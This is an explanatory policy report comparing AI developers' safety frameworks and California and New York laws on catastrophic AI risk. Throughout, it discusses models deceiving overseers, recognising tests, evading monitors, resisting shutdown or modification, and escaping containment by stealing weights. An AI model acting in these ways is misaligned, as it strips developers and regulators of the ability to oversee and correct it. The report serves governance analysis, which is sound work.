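This wording is strange in a tier for harm that is less than severe. Google says misalignment risks "may begin to arise" at the tracked level and expects them to become severe at the two research levels. But a model might become good at deceiving its overseers before it could automate a research team's work, and it would then remain in the lower tier.

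AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy among the risk areas in the original May 2024 framework. Version 2.0 covered deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Axios reported that version 3.0 dealt with models that might stop people from shutting them down or modifying them. Version 3.1 merges misalignment with AI research and does not mention shutdown.

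Of the two research levels, acceleration is harder to use as a warning because a model reaches it only after AI progress has sped up. Google does not specify how large the speedup must be, while OpenAI refers to fivefold acceleration and Anthropic to twofold. The automation level can give an earlier signal, but the phrase "any team of researchers" is also ambiguous. It could require the model to be able to replace a single team, or whichever team Google chooses.

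Google may use records of its own research progress to judge both levels. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own progress is good evidence of what a model can contribute. For misuse, by contrast, it has to allow for attackers who try harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities. Outsiders cannot easily check Google's research records.

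The framework uses the word "catastrophic" only once, when explaining the automation level. Unrestricted access to a model at this level could let "an actor (or AI systems)" with enough computing power quickly reach far more powerful capabilities. Google DeepMind writes that this could be catastrophic if there were no effective defence against "potentially superhuman AI systems wielded by threat actors". The words "or AI systems" allow for AI systems acting for themselves, but the catastrophe described involves people using them as weapons.

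### What Google must do when a model approaches or reaches a level

A model could cross a critical level between Google's periodic tests, so the company sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, usually with additional safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy to indicate danger, but it also lets the company change the threshold that triggers its own review.

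When a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, Google must develop safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk before a general release. It must also prepare a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A safety case might combine evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests, that attackers rarely get around the refusals, and that few people have attempted such attacks.

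At a misuse level, Google's own employees may use the model before deployment safeguards are in place. At the two research levels, Google must also approve the safeguards before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. None of these rules requires Google to stop developing the model. OpenAI's framework is stricter on paper because it requires a halt at its Critical level. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, made a narrower promise in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), saying that if a model reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "we would not be launching".

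Continued development depends on security, but the recommended security levels are not binding. Google can decide that weaker protection is adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google recommends security level 4 for automated research but emphasises that the whole industry must adopt that level. Anthropic makes much the same argument about its industry recommendations.

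Google may also consider other companies' models when it judges the risk of misuse, because its release is likely to add less danger if a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards. Google does not attach the conditions that OpenAI put on its comparable clause, such as announcing any adjustment. But it leaves rival models out of the factors it lists for judging deployments at the research levels, where this reasoning is weaker.

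The framework assigns the decision to accept the remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no committee or executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their chief executive takes part in the decision or delegates it.

Google planned to move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from Google DeepMind to its public policy division in September 2026, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article by Darth Sahara (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The move could make the assessors more independent of the people who build the models, but it would also put them in a division with its own interest in how governments see Google.

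Google can give a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment if its governance function accepts the residual risk. It can do this even with a model at a critical capability level, but it then needs a safety case. In autumn 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cyber defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described their version as free of guardrails. The general release followed on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

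### The results for Gemini 3.7 Flash

In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reported a result for every level in the framework. The model reached none of them, but it reached the alert thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

For biology and related threats, experts tried to get the model to help with two attack scenarios. It helped them modestly more than the web did. Some obtained accurate, usable information for every step of both scenarios, so Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold. Google still placed it below the critical level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details. That reasoning fits how Google derives its levels, since a group with few resources would probably lack an expert to steer the model.

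Google also ruled out the tracked level for CBRN weapons, which is harder to understand. The company sets alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than critical levels, so a model at the alert threshold should be close to enabling severe harm and should already enable significant harm. Google may have set the CBRN alert threshold early to allow for rapid progress, or the tracked and critical levels may be closer together than their names suggest. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without definitions of "significant" and "severe".

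The cyber alert was not new. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached it by February.

In tests related to human control, Gemini 3.7 Flash could recognise a test environment but could not get around the test's restrictions, so it remained below the tracked level. Its ability to recognise tests is a problem for future assessments. Google can excuse a model from further safeguards if it seems very unlikely to misbehave, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of this when the model can recognise that it is being tested.

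Google released the model with updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, and did not have to produce a safety case because no critical level applied. In September it released Gemini 3.8 Flash without a new full assessment. Google had found no material improvement in the areas the framework covers, and inferred from the earlier results that the new model was also unlikely to reach any critical level. The framework allows this, although an alert is supposed to warn that a model may cross a critical level before the next full assessment. Google's decision therefore relied heavily on its lighter check for new capabilities.

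Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on loss of control, a phrase that does not appear in the framework. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

### Whether Google can leave severity undefined

The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security standard but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The lack of a harm definition makes this problem worse, because if Google concludes that a model could not cause severe harm, critics have no figure to check that conclusion against.

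Google could argue that specifying a death toll would add little, because a company can test a model's abilities before anyone has died but cannot test how many people the model would kill. OpenAI's biological and cyber thresholds barely changed when it adopted a far lower death toll for regulators, which supports this argument.

This defence works for Google's research levels, which describe tasks and rates of progress. Evaluators can check whether a model does a research team's work without estimating how many people might die as a result. The defence works less well for the three misuse levels, which all include the phrase "at severe scale". Testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but someone must then decide whether the resulting harm would be severe. OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't require that judgement, because it refers to meaningful help for people with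 basic technical training.

A published figure would also make it easier to compare different risks. Without one, Google could consider a cyberattack severe at a much lower death toll than a pandemic, or the reverse, and nobody outside the company would know. The framework requires safeguards in proportion to a model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation", so the figure could affect how much protection Google considers sufficient.

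Public test results reduce the need to trust Google, but only if the company publishes them. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite its promises at the Seoul summit and elsewhere to be open about its models. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, and the company later published a card. Its practice has since improved, and the Argon report also covers independent testing in all three areas of misuse. But in the framework, Google promises to involve outsiders only "where required or appropriate".

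Google could define severe harm while keeping its capability tests. Its threat modellers already have to decide which scenarios are severe enough to matter, so they could publish the range of deaths or economic damage they have in mind. They could also state whether they would require stronger evidence of safety for scenarios that might kill everyone.

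## Meta, xAI and other developers

Meta and xAI both rewrote their safety frameworks in 2026, and neither new version contains the word "extinction" or "existential". Meta describes the catastrophes it wants to prevent but does not say how many deaths would make an event catastrophic. xAI gave a figure in 2025 and has since removed it.

Other developers disagree about which risks belong in a framework. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, prepares for the risk that models could copy themselves. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, concentrates on more familiar harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

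### How Frontier Model Forum members choose their risks

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described how its members, which all had frameworks by then, decide what to include. It considers a framework especially valuable for a risk with four features:

- AI adds to the danger, and is not just another way to get what a search engine already offers.
- The harm could be severe and widespread. For economic damage, the Forum suggests tens of billions of dollars.
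- There is a credible pathway to extreme harm.
- The harm could be immediate, or irreversible once it starts.

Extinction would be severe and irreversible, but companies may disagree about whether any pathway to it is credible. The Forum accepts that a credible risk can be unlikely, and that some potential disasters are large enough to justify preparing for them anyway. It also warns developers against becoming "overly speculative", because they have little evidence about how these harms would occur. It does not specify how much evidence is enough, and does not mention extinction or existential risk.

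To find pathways to harm, companies can start with a disaster, such as a biological attack, and work back to the help an AI model might give, or they can start with something a model can do and consider where it might lead. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. A company that only worked forward from abilities it can already test might overlook disasters that depend on abilities no model has yet.

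Frameworks typically set a capability threshold and then a residual-risk threshold, which determines whether the company may deploy the model or train it further. Companies describe capability thresholds in some detail, but the Forum's examples of residual-risk thresholds are phrases such as Amazon's requirement that safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". The Forum thinks that decisions about how much risk to accept ultimately require public debate, but for now each company makes them itself.

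The Frontier Model Forum also describes "outcome-based" thresholds, which Meta uses in its framework. A company that uses them writes down how someone might use a model to cause an unacceptable outcome, then tests how much its own model would help.

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 7 April 2026 and replaced the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It begins with eight catastrophic outcomes. Three involve cyberattacks or fraud, three involve chemical or biological weapons, and two involve loss of control. Meta expects these outcomes to change less over time than the abilities of AI models do.

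For each outcome, Meta writes one or more threat scenarios and lists the abilities a model would need to contribute to them. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, small groups learn enough science to carry out complex laboratory procedures. To help them, a model would need graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain it to non-experts. Meta tests for such abilities and, if the model does well, runs harder tests such as uplift studies.

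Meta's criteria for choosing outcomes closely match four of OpenAI's five. The outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it counts an outcome as plausible only if it can simulate at least one scenario that leads to it. A company can simulate steps towards extinction, such as the design of a new pathogen, though nobody can simulate extinction as a whole.

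Meta defines catastrophic outcomes as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity". Extinction fits this description, but one of Meta's eight outcomes is large-scale fraud that causes mass casualties or "significant financial loss". Criminals could steal hundreds of millions of dollars without any lasting effect on humanity, and Meta gives no figure for what counts as significant.

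### What Meta does at each risk level

Meta assigns each model a risk level before it adds safeguards.

| Risk level | What the model could do | Response in 2025 | Response since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Shows relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Substantially contribute to a threat scenario if Meta deployed it | Do not release | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
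| Critical | Substantially contribute during continued development, or uniquely enable a scenario in a way that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment | Stop | Continue development only with safeguards that reduce the risk |

In its 2025 framework, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that it would be the essential controlling factor. Since April 2026, its main test has been whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it would be a material factor. Suppose a trained chemist with stolen equipment uses a model to fix a procedure that keeps failing. This might not count as unique enablement, because the model did not make the attack possible on its own, but it should count as a substantial contribution.

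Meta's new responses are closer to its earlier ones than their weaker-sounding labels suggest. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the earlier framework required Meta to stop development only if it could not mitigate a critical risk. Meta still says it will continue developing a critical model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But its table of thresholds is vaguer, requiring catastrophic risks to be "within acceptable levels".

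Security is a clearer weakness, because Meta's wording is more flexible for more dangerous models. Meta promises to protect a critical model's weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but does not attach that qualification to high-risk models.

Meta also says that a model can be critical, the highest risk level, if it introduces new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta cannot "adequately characterize or bound". This matters for extinction because Meta could assign that level without knowing whether the model might cause thousands of deaths or billions.

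Meta called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" when announcing it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*. Its first report under the new rules, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, found the residual risk acceptable in all three areas. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated that model high risk before safeguards, although its loss-of-control risk was moderate or lower. Meta concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower in every area, and released the model. Under the framework, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can approve a deployment.

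### How strict Meta's tests are

Meta's first cybersecurity test gives a model ten attempts at each simple hacking exercise. If the model's success rate within ten attempts is at least 75% in any category of exercises, Meta provisionally treats it as high-risk and does not deploy it until it has taken harder tests. The test is cautious because a model that solved an exercise on only 13% of single attempts would have about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten, if the attempts were independent. To confirm the high rating, Meta looks for a result such as a complete attack on a simulated corporate network that sets off no alarms.

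Meta's example of adequate biological safeguards is more lenient. On BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, Meta would expect safe responses to at least 80% of ordinary requests and 40% of requests designed to defeat the safeguards. A model could therefore pass while answering one in five of the ordinary dangerous requests. Meta gives these figures as an illustration and may raise them for more capable models, but they are a low standard for a model that could help people make weapons.

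Meta is also inconsistent about what it compares its models with. It calls a catastrophic outcome "net new" if people could not cause it without general-purpose AI, but in its uplift studies it plans to give the control group existing AI models. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure with the internet alone, 20% with existing models and 25% with Meta's new one. The new model's success rate is 15 percentage points higher than the rate without AI, but the study would measure only the five-point gain over existing models. A series of such releases could produce the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

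Meta sometimes publishes model weights, which anyone can then copy and modify. For these releases, it tests whether people could restore dangerous abilities through further training. This matters because Meta cannot recall the weights if it later finds a problem.

### Loss of control as the failure of two defences

In 2026, Meta added loss of control to its framework. It defines this as people no longer being able to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could significantly affect the world, with no feasible way to regain that ability. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a broader definition that could also include a temporary failure. Meta's definition is closer to existential risk because it requires the loss to be irrecoverable, although Meta does not make that connection.

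For loss of control, Meta counts losing either of two defences as a catastrophic outcome. These are its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model afterwards. Meta chose them because their failure would pose a catastrophic risk and it can identify and measure how they might fail. It does not list the disasters that might follow because it considers many of them impossible to foresee. It assumes that an uncontrolled system would eventually cause catastrophic harm, since the system would not always behave as intended. This approach lets Meta respond to a loss of control before anyone has been hurt, without having to estimate how many people might die.

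Meta begins with simple tests, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If a model passes, Meta runs harder tests, such as whether it can do a senior research engineer's work or evade monitors.

Meta would also take notice if AI progress accelerated substantially. One sign would be models reaching the top of new benchmarks within six months of their release. This would have to happen in several fields, with at least two recent benchmarks in each over 18 months. Outsiders could check this measure against public results, whereas Google relies partly on internal records of its research. But if researchers responded to better models by writing much harder benchmarks, progress could accelerate without meeting Meta's definition.

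Meta is still studying two other ways people might lose control of AI. People could come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer understand or override its decisions, or an AI system could escape containment, for example by stealing its own weights or acquiring money and computing power. Meta says these may be just as important, but it does not yet know how to test for them rigorously. It therefore has no threshold for gradual dependence on AI, which might be the hardest loss of control to reverse.

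### xAI's harm figures and benchmark scores

The company that published these frameworks as xAI is now legally SpaceXAI LLC and calls itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). xAI's draft framework (2025) set the threshold for severe harm at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The company has changed its definition twice since then.

| Version | Harm definition | Scores required for deployment |
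|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry requests; be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark |
| December 2025 | California's definition: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same |
| June 2026 | No figure | None |

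xAI's August *Risk Management Framework* (2025) used the death toll to help decide which user requests deserved the most attention. It focused on those with a "foreseeable and non-trivial" risk of causing that much harm through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It did not apply the figure to loss of control. The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), covered loss of control by adopting California's definition, which includes a model evading its developer's control.

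xAI differed most from other companies in using benchmark scores as thresholds. For loss of control it chose MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model could be dishonest 49% of the time and still meet xAI's requirement.

A model's MASK score is only loosely related to the danger that it will escape human control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A chatbot that lies often may be far too weak to escape, while a much more capable model may answer MASK's questions honestly but hide its aims in situations that matter more. xAI acknowledged that models may behave differently if they recognise a test.

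Neither score measured what a model could do. xAI set the same limit of one restricted answer in 20 for a weak model and for one that could help design a new pathogen, although the second model's answers could do far more damage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all ask for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous.

Meta also uses MASK, alongside other evidence, but only for models that have already shown certain abilities. It gives 40% as an illustrative minimum score. If this is the share of honest answers, Meta would tolerate even more dishonesty than xAI did.

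xAI did not apply its own rule strictly. It decided that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, were not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the rule made no exception for a model's intended use. A programming model may also be more relevant to loss of control than an ordinary chatbot, because it can write and run software.

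That criticism was possible only because xAI had published a specific score. In June 2026 it replaced its scores with a general promise to deploy models only if their risks are "acceptable". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) refers to risk tiers and safety margins but does not describe them. The old thresholds were poor measures of catastrophic risk, but outsiders could at least check the one based on MASK, a public benchmark. They could not check the limit on restricted answers, because xAI measured it with an internal benchmark.

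The new version covers more risks, including harmful manipulation. In 2025 xAI judged its models less capable than a human professional at cyberattacks and relied on ordinary refusals to prevent them. It now says frontier models can give meaningful help with finding targets, developing exploits and planning operations. It tests its models for these abilities and uses filters and monitoring as well as refusals.

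xAI comes closest to an extinction scenario when it mentions speculation that a superintelligent system might escape its developers and "wreak havoc on the public". It calls such scenarios speculative and hard to specify. It tests for related abilities, such as hacking, and for tendencies such as deception, but does not consider how far the havoc might spread. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

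xAI says it may temporarily shut down a system if it finds that keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk. The August 2025 version referred to the likelihood of a catastrophic event instead of a risk. The new wording covers more situations, but in both versions xAI says only that it "may" act.

### Seven other developers

METR's December 2025 comparison shows how much other companies' frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in whether they describe conditions for halting.

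| Developer | Main risks covered | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes | No |
| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication, possibly biological weapons | No | Yes |
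| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs, insecure code | No | No |

METR quotes general descriptions of capability thresholds from Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Magic. None of these descriptions mentions extinction, but the risks in the table suggest that some of the companies have considered dangers that could lead to it.

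Magic's policy covers models that can replicate and adapt on their own, an ability that OpenAI moved to its Research Categories in 2025. It also covers models that help a non-expert make "a viable pandemic agent". A pandemic would be more serious than most local attacks because it could spread across the world, but Magic does not specify how many people it might kill.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives loss of control unusual prominence as one of only two main risks. But METR does not list Naver among the companies with capability thresholds, so it is unclear which capabilities Naver would consider a serious danger. G42 does have thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but its initial list has none for a model that escapes human control.

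Microsoft grades its models from low to critical. In biology and related fields, a model is critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes it much easier for someone with little skill to develop a known one. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available. Microsoft explicitly includes models whose weights anyone can download among those tools, so a dangerous public release by another developer could make Microsoft's own model seem less risky. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's document for regulators, says the company expects to revise it significantly as AI and risk management develop.

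NVIDIA and Cohere focus less on extreme events. NVIDIA assigns risk categories according to a model's abilities, intended use and level of autonomy. This suits a company whose models have many specialised uses, since the same ability may be harmless in a translation tool and dangerous in a robot. But the intended use is a poor guide to the worst case if someone steals the model or uses it for another purpose.

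Cohere's framework covers the problems its business customers are most likely to encounter, such as insecure code and discriminatory decisions. Cohere may be right that these will harm more people in the near future, but its framework leaves out extreme risks, so the company has no plan for what to do if one of its models becomes capable enough to pose them. The framework is the only one of the twelve in METR's comparison with no conditions for halting either deployment or development.

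### Red and yellow lines in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a major Chinese research institute, wrote its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The laboratory applied it to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The framework examines three parts of each risk: the environment where people deploy the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. For a cyberattack, these might be a model with access to hacking tools, a criminal group, and the ability to find unknown flaws in software. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by restricting the tools or vetting the users, without changing the model's abilities.

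For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line and a red line. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning, and the developer should then strengthen its safeguards and control deployment more tightly. The red line marks an intolerable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend deployment, development or both. OpenAI requires a similar halt at its Critical level, but Google has no such rule.

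The laboratory tested models for seven kinds of risk. Several are related to loss of control, including AI research without human control and strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve its aims. The others include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation. Like most Western developers, the laboratory looks for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe but does not name extinction among the risks.

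## Legal definitions in California, New York and the European Union

California and New York have passed laws that specify how many deaths make an AI risk catastrophic, which companies used to decide for themselves. The European Union requires developers to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, but sets no threshold for deaths and lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. California's law does not mention human extinction, although the legislature's analysts cited it as a reason to regulate.

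### California's definition of catastrophic risk

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to one of two harms. The first is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The second is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. Either harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

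- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that involves both a large enough harm and one of three pathways to it. A model that evades control, for example, meets the definition only if this could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the three pathways as if any one of them were enough.

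The pathways leave out some serious dangers. The definition would probably not cover a criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack and directs each step, because the cyber pathway requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra did cover people who use the model as a tool for such attacks. The definition also omits large-scale manipulation, which Google DeepMind tracks.

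SB 53 makes four exclusions:

- information that is already public in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model
- harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute
- lawful activity of the federal government
- falls in the value of shares, which do not count as property damage

The first exclusion avoids one form of "risk creep". A developer can't defend its model's advice on weapons as harmless by pointing out that a rival's model already gives the same advice. The exclusion for the federal government is much broader, and appears to cover any lawful military use of AI, however many people it endangers.

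An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would meet California's definition if a model had given expert help with the pathogen. A sudden attack by an AI system that had escaped control would also meet it. A gradual loss of control fits the definition less well because there might be no single incident, which is also a problem with OpenAI's figure for regulators.

The definition also leaves probability vague, since a "material" risk could mean a chance of one in ten or one in 10,000. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to this while the bill was still in the legislature. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes its argument that the definition lacked clear thresholds and that evading human control was too abstract a risk. The association also feared that companies might be investigated for what a model could do rather than what it had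 done. But a law that applied only after a model had caused a catastrophe would do little to prevent the first one.

### What California developers must publish and report

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its handling of risks from models used inside the company. The law does not specify what the thresholds or safeguards should be.

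A large developer must review its framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

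All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The threshold for reporting is much lower than 50 casualties. A developer must report a single injury if it results from a loss of control over a model or from the theft of its weights. It must also report an incident in which nobody was hurt if a model deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Reports of such deception could give the state an early warning that a model was becoming uncontrollable, which the definition of catastrophic risk alone would not.

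The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies when a developer fails to publish or report required information, makes false statements, or breaches its own framework. SB 53 sets no penalty for causing a catastrophe, although other laws might, and it gives the state no power to stop a release.

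Because a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has some reason to make them vague. In June 2026, six months after the law took effect, xAI replaced its numerical limits with a promise to keep risks "acceptable". There is no evidence that the law prompted this change, but the new wording left regulators with less to check.

### Where the figures came from

California's figures go back to an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

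The first versions of SB 1047 measured harm differently depending on its cause. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the April 2024 version set the threshold at "mass casualties" for weapons of mass destruction, but at $500 million in damage for cyberattacks and for criminal conduct by a model acting autonomously. A cyberattack that killed many people but caused less than $500 million in damage could therefore qualify only under a general clause on comparably severe threats.

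In June 2024 an Assembly committee proposed adding mass casualties as an alternative to the $500 million in both cases. Neither that text nor the later version of the bill specified how many casualties would qualify.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) praised the bill as a strong way to oversee AI because people might lose control of autonomous systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee took those words from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. It also reproduced the 2023 statement on extinction and named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories. The bill's definition of critical harm does not mention extinction.

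Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the passages of his veto message that legislators later quoted, he objected to which models the bill covered rather than to its definition of harm. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that its strict rules would apply even to basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

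Newsom then set up a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53. The new bill changed the figures twice:

| Version | People harmed | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million |
| SB 1047, later version | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except for weapons |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
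| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a casualty threshold of 100 in July. By 2 September the threshold had fallen to 50, which broadened the law. Most of the other late amendments narrowed it. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

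The final analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), does not include the lower casualty figure in its list of amendments. Its discussion of the definition gives no reason for the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

The governor's experts had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee reasoned that each of the three pathways involved something that used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a new one.

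Extinction came up again at the last committee hearing, on 11 September 2025. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice-chair, asked Wiener what the worst scenario was and what could "destroy the human race". He mentioned weapons of mass destruction, attacks on banks and the electric grid, and cybercrime on a huge scale, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He did not describe a way for AI to cause extinction, and he left out loss of control, although it was in his bill. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

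A low threshold is easier to defend in SB 53 than it would have been in SB 1047. If a law only requires companies to explain and report risks, including smaller disasters burdens them relatively little and gives the state more information. The same threshold could be much more burdensome in a law that can keep a model off the market. This may also explain why OpenAI accepts a threshold of 50 deaths in its document for regulators but reserves its Preparedness Framework for much larger harms.

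### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally had a higher casualty threshold and stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the act's definition of "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Serious injuries also counted towards the 100. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is harder to show than California's foreseeable and material risk.

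The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of the text and keep several of New York's own provisions.

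Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendments aligned some key definitions with California's. The casualty figure is presumably now more than 50, as in SB 53.

The final act appears to drop the power to block a release. According to Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, it requires developers to file disclosures, publish and follow a risk management framework, and report safety incidents. These duties are similar to California's and let the developer decide whether to release a model.

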